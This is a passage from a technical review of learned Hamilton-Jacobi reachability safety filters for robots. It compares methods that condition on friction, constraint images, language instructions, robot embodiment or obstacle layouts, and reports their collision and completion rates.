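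Seo and Bajcsy instead prepare for errors by training the safety policy against the worst plausible prediction. They filtered 1,000 Dubins car action sequences, half of which would fail under the worst disturbance. When steering could reverse, the failure rate was 11.4% with the ordinary latent filter and 3.8% with theirs. When the car could be pushed sideways and forward, the rate was 21.8% with the ordinary filter and 2.1% with theirs. On a real robot arm, their filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

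This protects the robot from the first bad outcome, before any error appears. But the set of plausible predictions comes from the variation in the training recordings, and the method is designed to exclude latent states unlike any in those recordings. It can prepare a robot for a spatula that is sometimes oily if the recordings include oily spatulas. If every recorded car moved at the same speed, the set may not cover a road that makes the car 1.5 times faster, and the filter would again have to rely on observing the error.

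## Changing the constraint, the scene or the robot without retraining

The filters that adapt to wrong predictions still use a fixed definition of failure. The filter for the bag of sweets, for example, prevents only spills. If someone puts a glass on the table and wants the arm to avoid it, engineers have to change the margin function ℓ and learn V again, because V is the lowest value of that margin.

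V also depends on the dynamics, which is why it changed when wet leaves weakened the car's brakes. New software can have the same effect on a walking robot. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) explains that engineers often describe a four-legged robot by a simplified model whose dynamics depend on the program that controls its legs, so a filter computed for one program does not readily protect a robot that uses another. The robot's body matters too, because two different arms can hold their grippers in the same place with their elbows in different places, and only one elbow may be about to hit something.

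A grid solver can recompute a small problem in a fraction of a second, but retraining a learned value function takes much longer. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao needed 10 to 48 minutes of DeepReach training for each new obstacle layout, even for a Dubins car. Training one of the language-conditioned filters described below took three to five days.

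### Avoidable one at a time, but not together

Computing a separate value function for each constraint and using the lowest value at each state fails when the escape from one obstacle leads into another, although it worked for the robot with independent brakes sliding towards a corner.

The Dubins car from the grid example moves at 1 m/s and has a turning radius of 0.8 m. Two round obstacles of radius 0.5 m lie ahead, one on each side of its line of travel. Each centre is 0.9 m in front of the car and 0.4 m to the side, so the obstacles overlap.

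If only the left obstacle is there, the car turns hard right. The centre of its turning circle is then √(0.9² + 1.2²) = 1.5 m from the centre of the obstacle. Subtracting the two radii leaves a clearance of 0.2 m. By symmetry, the car clears the right obstacle by the same distance if it turns left.

| Obstacles | Best action | V |
|---|---|---|
| Left only | Turn hard right | +0.2 m |
| Right only | Turn hard left | +0.2 m |
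| Both | Drive straight on | −0.1 m |

With both obstacles in place, turning right takes the car about 0.3 m into the right one. The least bad choice is to drive straight, which takes it 0.1 m into both. The lower of the two single-obstacle values is +0.2, so the shortcut labels the state safe although a collision is certain.

Taking the minimum of the obstacles' separate values can overestimate the true V but never underestimate it, because another obstacle can only lower the margin along a trajectory. A state with a negative minimum is therefore unsafe, but one with a positive minimum may be unsafe too. Jang and Xiao tested this shortcut with accurate values for each obstacle, in scenes with dead ends too tight for the car to turn round in. The car collided in 1.3% of simulated runs that started from states labelled safe.

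Moving vehicles cause the same difficulty. Chen, Shih and Tomlin (2016), in *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that avoiding one vehicle can create an unavoidable conflict with a third. They coordinate three vehicles so that vehicle 1 avoids vehicle 2, 2 avoids 3, and 3 avoids 1. Each vehicle then has only one to avoid, and every pair is covered. They prove that this keeps all three apart if each vehicle can still avoid its assigned one at the start. Four vehicles form six pairs, so one assignment per vehicle cannot cover them all. Coordination also does not help with obstacles, which cannot move out of the way.

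### Making the constraint an input

A value function can instead take the constraint as an additional input, c. The recursion stays the same:

V(s; c) = min{ ℓ(s; c), max over actions u of V(next state; c) }

The program keeps c fixed within each simulated trajectory and varies it between trajectories. For instance, the braking formula V = d − v²/(2a) gives the right value for any brakes if a is an input. A network has to learn from examples how the value depends on c, and somebody has to supply the right c while the robot runs.

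*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a racing car with eight state variables. Besides the state, its network receives the tyre friction, the strength of the worst-case disturbance and the track edges for the next 254 m. In simulation, the filter kept the car within the track edges on 11 tracks that were not in the training data, with friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0, the range covered in training. The share of time it intervened was within 1.2 percentage points of that for filters trained on each test track, and the car's speed was within 0.09 m/s.

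A full-size car with the filter also stayed within its boundaries in every session while driving close to the limit of its grip. However, the margin is the distance from the car's centre of gravity to the edge, so a wheel could cross the line without counting as a failure.

### An image of the state to avoid

Friction can be specified by a single number, but a failure visible only in images needs another kind of description. With *AnySafe*, the user supplies a photograph of the failure, such as chocolates in a forbidden part of a table. The world model encodes the photograph as a latent state z_c, and the value function takes both z_c and the current latent state z as inputs.

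The margin depends on how similar the two are. *Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two vectors and ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. Applied directly to the latent states, it does not track the differences that matter for the failure. The researchers therefore train a small network, the *failure projector*, to convert each latent state into a vector whose similarity to others reflects the positions of the relevant objects. For a Dubins car, two images showing the car in positions D metres apart should have a similarity of 1 − D²/√2, but no less than −1. With negative values meaning failure, the margin is

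ℓ(z; z_c) = −similarity − δ

where the threshold δ determines how close counts as failure. If the projector were exact, images of cars 0.5 m apart would have a similarity of 0.82, so δ = −0.82 would put the edge of the failure set at 0.5 m. A car 1 m from the forbidden position would then have a margin of +0.53, and one 0.3 m from it a margin of −0.11.

Because the projector is not exact, the researchers choose δ by conformal calibration on pairs of held-out images. For the car, they set δ so that 99.5% of pairs less than 0.5 m apart should count as failures. The calibration covers errors in the similarity but not in V.

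Changing δ does not require retraining. Subtracting a constant from every margin lowers V by the same constant, because minima, maxima and averages all shift with the margins. When the researchers calibrated one trained filter for distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach to the forbidden position averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m.

During training, each imagined rollout uses a random image from the recordings as the constraint. The researchers tested the result on 50 constraint images and compared it with a grid solution. The fixed filters in the table were tested only on the obstacle they were trained on.

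| Filter | Unsafe states labelled safe | Safe states labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed constraint, failure classifier | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Fixed constraint, similarity margin | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| Any image as constraint | 8.2% | 3.4% |
| Any image, without the projector | 48.0% | 0.9% |

The adaptable filter missed twice as many unsafe states as the fixed filter with a classifier. But the fixed filter with a similarity margin did almost as badly, so most of the loss seems to come from the margin and little from handling many constraints. Variety in training also mattered, since the share of unsafe states labelled safe rose to 22% when the researchers used only nine representative constraints.

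*AnySafe* replayed 30 recorded sweeps towards various forbidden regions on a real arm that sweeps chocolates across a table. With the filter, the chocolates came too close to the forbidden region less than 2% of the time. The researchers also trained three fixed filters, each for a different region, and then chose a constraint image between two of the regions. In a replayed sweep, *AnySafe*'s value function detected the new unsafe set, but none of the fixed filters did.

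The filter interpolates between familiar scenes. The researchers assume that the constraint image resembles the images used to train the world model, and leave other images to future work. They also trained the projector only on object positions, so giving the filter a photograph of a broken glass would not make it prevent breakage.

### An instruction in words

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* replaces the photograph with a sentence such as "avoid the wine bottle". The filter uses part of π₀.₅, a model that turns images and written instructions into robot movements. This part takes in two camera views, the arm's own measurements and the safety instruction, and produces 968 vectors. The filter averages these into one vector of 2,048 numbers. Changing the instruction therefore changes the critic's input, even when the scene stays the same.

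The researchers trained the critic on simulated trajectories, with margins computed from the true distances between objects. They had hoped to use a vision-language model to detect failures from the images, but the best of eleven models detected only 56% of them, and several detected almost none.

In two of the tasks, a simulated arm had to move a block or wipe a table without touching one or two named objects. In the others, it had to stack blocks in a given order, and the instruction named the colour to grasp next. The researchers compared a single filter that accepts all instructions for a task with separate filters for each object or colour. Every entry comes from 50 scenes.

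| Task | Violations: no filter | Violations: separate filters | Violations: shared filter | Completed: no filter | Completed: separate filters | Completed: shared filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block | 76% | 56% | 46% | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wipe a table | 84% | 58% | 72% | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Stack three blocks | 100% | 26% | 20% | 0% | 34% | 52% |
| Stack four blocks | 100% | 50% | 36% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

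For stacking, a run also counts as a violation if the arm never grasped a block. For wiping, the completion score is the average share of dirt removed.

The shared filter did about as well as the separate ones on most tasks, but neither kind was reliable. On the table-wiping task, both left almost all the dirt in place and still allowed many collisions. Combining constraints remained a problem even when instructions could cover two objects at once. When two forbidden objects stood close together, the safety policy sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other.

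The researchers also checked whether the filter followed the wording or avoided every object. They placed two objects in the scene, named one as forbidden, and sent the arm towards each in turn. In the block-moving task, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the permitted one in 74%.

With objects that the filter had not seen in training, such as a moka pot, these figures were 52% and 60%, so the filter hardly distinguished between forbidden and permitted objects. New colours caused less trouble. The arm still followed the order in 82% of runs with three blocks, but with four blocks the rate fell from 64% to 44%. When the blocks had new shapes as well as new colours, the rate for three blocks was 72%.

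All these instructions were either to "avoid" an object or to "grasp" a block. Handling a new kind of rule, such as keeping a cup upright, would be a much larger step. The researchers describe the restriction to known types of constraint as a limitation.

### Robots with different bodies

Many robot-control models give the same gripper commands to different robots, but a gripper movement that is safe for one arm may swing another arm's elbow into an obstacle. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one filter for several robots by describing each robot as a list of its moving parts.

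Each part has a vector that includes its position, orientation and velocity. Positions are relative to the arm's base and divided by the arm's reach, so similar poses of a long and a short arm give similar numbers. The network compares each part with the scene, using the distance and direction to every patch of the camera images. The critic gives every part a safety score and uses approximately the lowest. The safety policy outputs an angle change for each joint, so the same network can control arms with six or seven joints.

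The tests used five simulated two-armed robots and five tasks, with a box placed in the way. Each of five filters was trained on four of the robots and tested on all five. The table shows how often each robot collided with the box, averaged over the tasks.

| Robot | No filter | Filter trained with this robot | Filter trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75% | 43% | 40% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66% | 13% | 44% |
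| Franka-Panda | 66% | 57% | 60% |
| UR5-WSG | 61% | 57% | 48% |
| Piper | 52% | 29% | 56% |
| Average | 64% | 40% | 50% |

The filter reduced collisions on four of the five unfamiliar robots and increased them on Piper. Franka-Panda is the hardest test of transfer because it has seven joints per arm and the others have six. Its collisions fell only slightly, from 165 to 151 in 250 runs. Although the filter was not trained on any of the five robots, the pretrained image and robot encoders may have been trained on some of them.

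The collision rate was lowest when the filter had trained with Aloha-AgileX, but that robot then completed only 2% of its tasks, compared with 24% without a filter.

The discount factor may explain some of the remaining collisions. Tabbara and colleagues used γ = 0.9 and 25 steps a second. With this γ, an unavoidable failure can look safe from only seven steps (0.28 s) away. The filter is also too slow for a real robot at this rate, because a check takes 73 ms and the robot needs a new command every 40 ms.

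### New obstacle layouts when the state is known

Jang and Xiao study an easier problem, in which the filter receives the robot's exact state and the position and size of every obstacle. They want the filter to accept new layouts without labelling unsafe states as safe.

They first limit how many obstacles the network has to handle. Capping the margin at a small positive number m leaves the safe set unchanged, because the margin's sign stays the same everywhere. A robot with top speed v can travel at most vT in a period T, so an obstacle farther away than vT + m cannot affect the capped value. For their Dubins car, with a speed of 0.6, a period of 1 and a cap of 0.2, the network needs only the obstacles within 0.8. It can therefore train on small scenes and work in large ones. If more than six obstacles are within range, the program merges some into larger ones that cover them, which can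 only make the filter more conservative.

They also change the training objective. DeepReach's errors can make V too high or too low, so Jang and Xiao instead look for a function W that meets two conditions:

W ≤ ℓ everywhere, and ∂W/∂t + H ≥ 0 wherever W ≥ 0

The second condition means that some action keeps W from falling. If W is 0.1 now, the robot can keep it at 0.1 or more, and since the margin is never below W, the robot stays safe. Setting W to −100 everywhere would also meet both conditions but would label no state safe, so training pushes W as high as the conditions allow. The program also searches for layouts that violate the second condition and trains on them again.

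The network's structure enforces the first condition almost exactly, but training meets the second only approximately, so Jang and Xiao claim no formal guarantee. For the Dubins car, they found no unsafe states labelled safe and no collisions in nine kinds of layout with at most six obstacles in range. W labelled 97% to nearly 100% of the true safe set as safe. A retrained version of the network from *One Filter to Deploy Them All* labelled over 99% of that set as safe, but it also labelled some unsafe states safe in every scene.

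They then tested a ten-dimensional quadrotor in rooms with spherical obstacles. Sparse rooms had up to six spheres, dense rooms had 10 to 14, and a larger room with nine times the floor area had 41 to 59. The table compares their method with a network that receives the obstacle positions and sizes directly, and with DeepReach trained separately for each scene.

| Scene | Jang and Xiao: safe set recovered | Jang and Xiao: collisions | Direct obstacle inputs: recovered | Direct obstacle inputs: collisions | DeepReach per scene: recovered | DeepReach per scene: collisions |
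|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5% | 0.004% | 99.8% | 0.05% | 100% | 0.10% |
| Dense | 79.3% | 0.16% | 99.0% | 0.60% | 99.7% | 0.29% |
| Large | 96.4% | 0.025% | 97.8% | 0.18% | 99.8% | 13.2% |

Grid methods cannot compute the true safe set here, so recovery is measured as a share of a reference set. The reference set contains the states from which at least one of 1,027 trial control sequences avoids every obstacle for one second.

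In 59% of situations in the dense rooms, merging produced spheres larger than any in training. The method became much more cautious, but collisions also rose, from about one in 25,000 runs to one in 625.

These rates are far lower than those for the filters that use images and words, but the tests differ. The quadrotor started only from states labelled safe and followed the safety policy throughout, whereas the other filters had to correct a task policy that was steering the robot toward an obstacle. The quadrotor's value function also assumes no disturbance and covers only one second, so it can miss a crash that is already unavoidable but more than a second away.

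Exact obstacle descriptions also let the program check whether a situation lies within the training range. In one crowded scene for the Dubins car, the network labelled 784 unsafe grid points as safe. All of them involved merged obstacles larger than those in training, and the range check flagged every one. It is harder to tell when a constraint given as a photograph or a sentence is too unfamiliar for the filter, because neither comes with a comparable list of sizes and counts.
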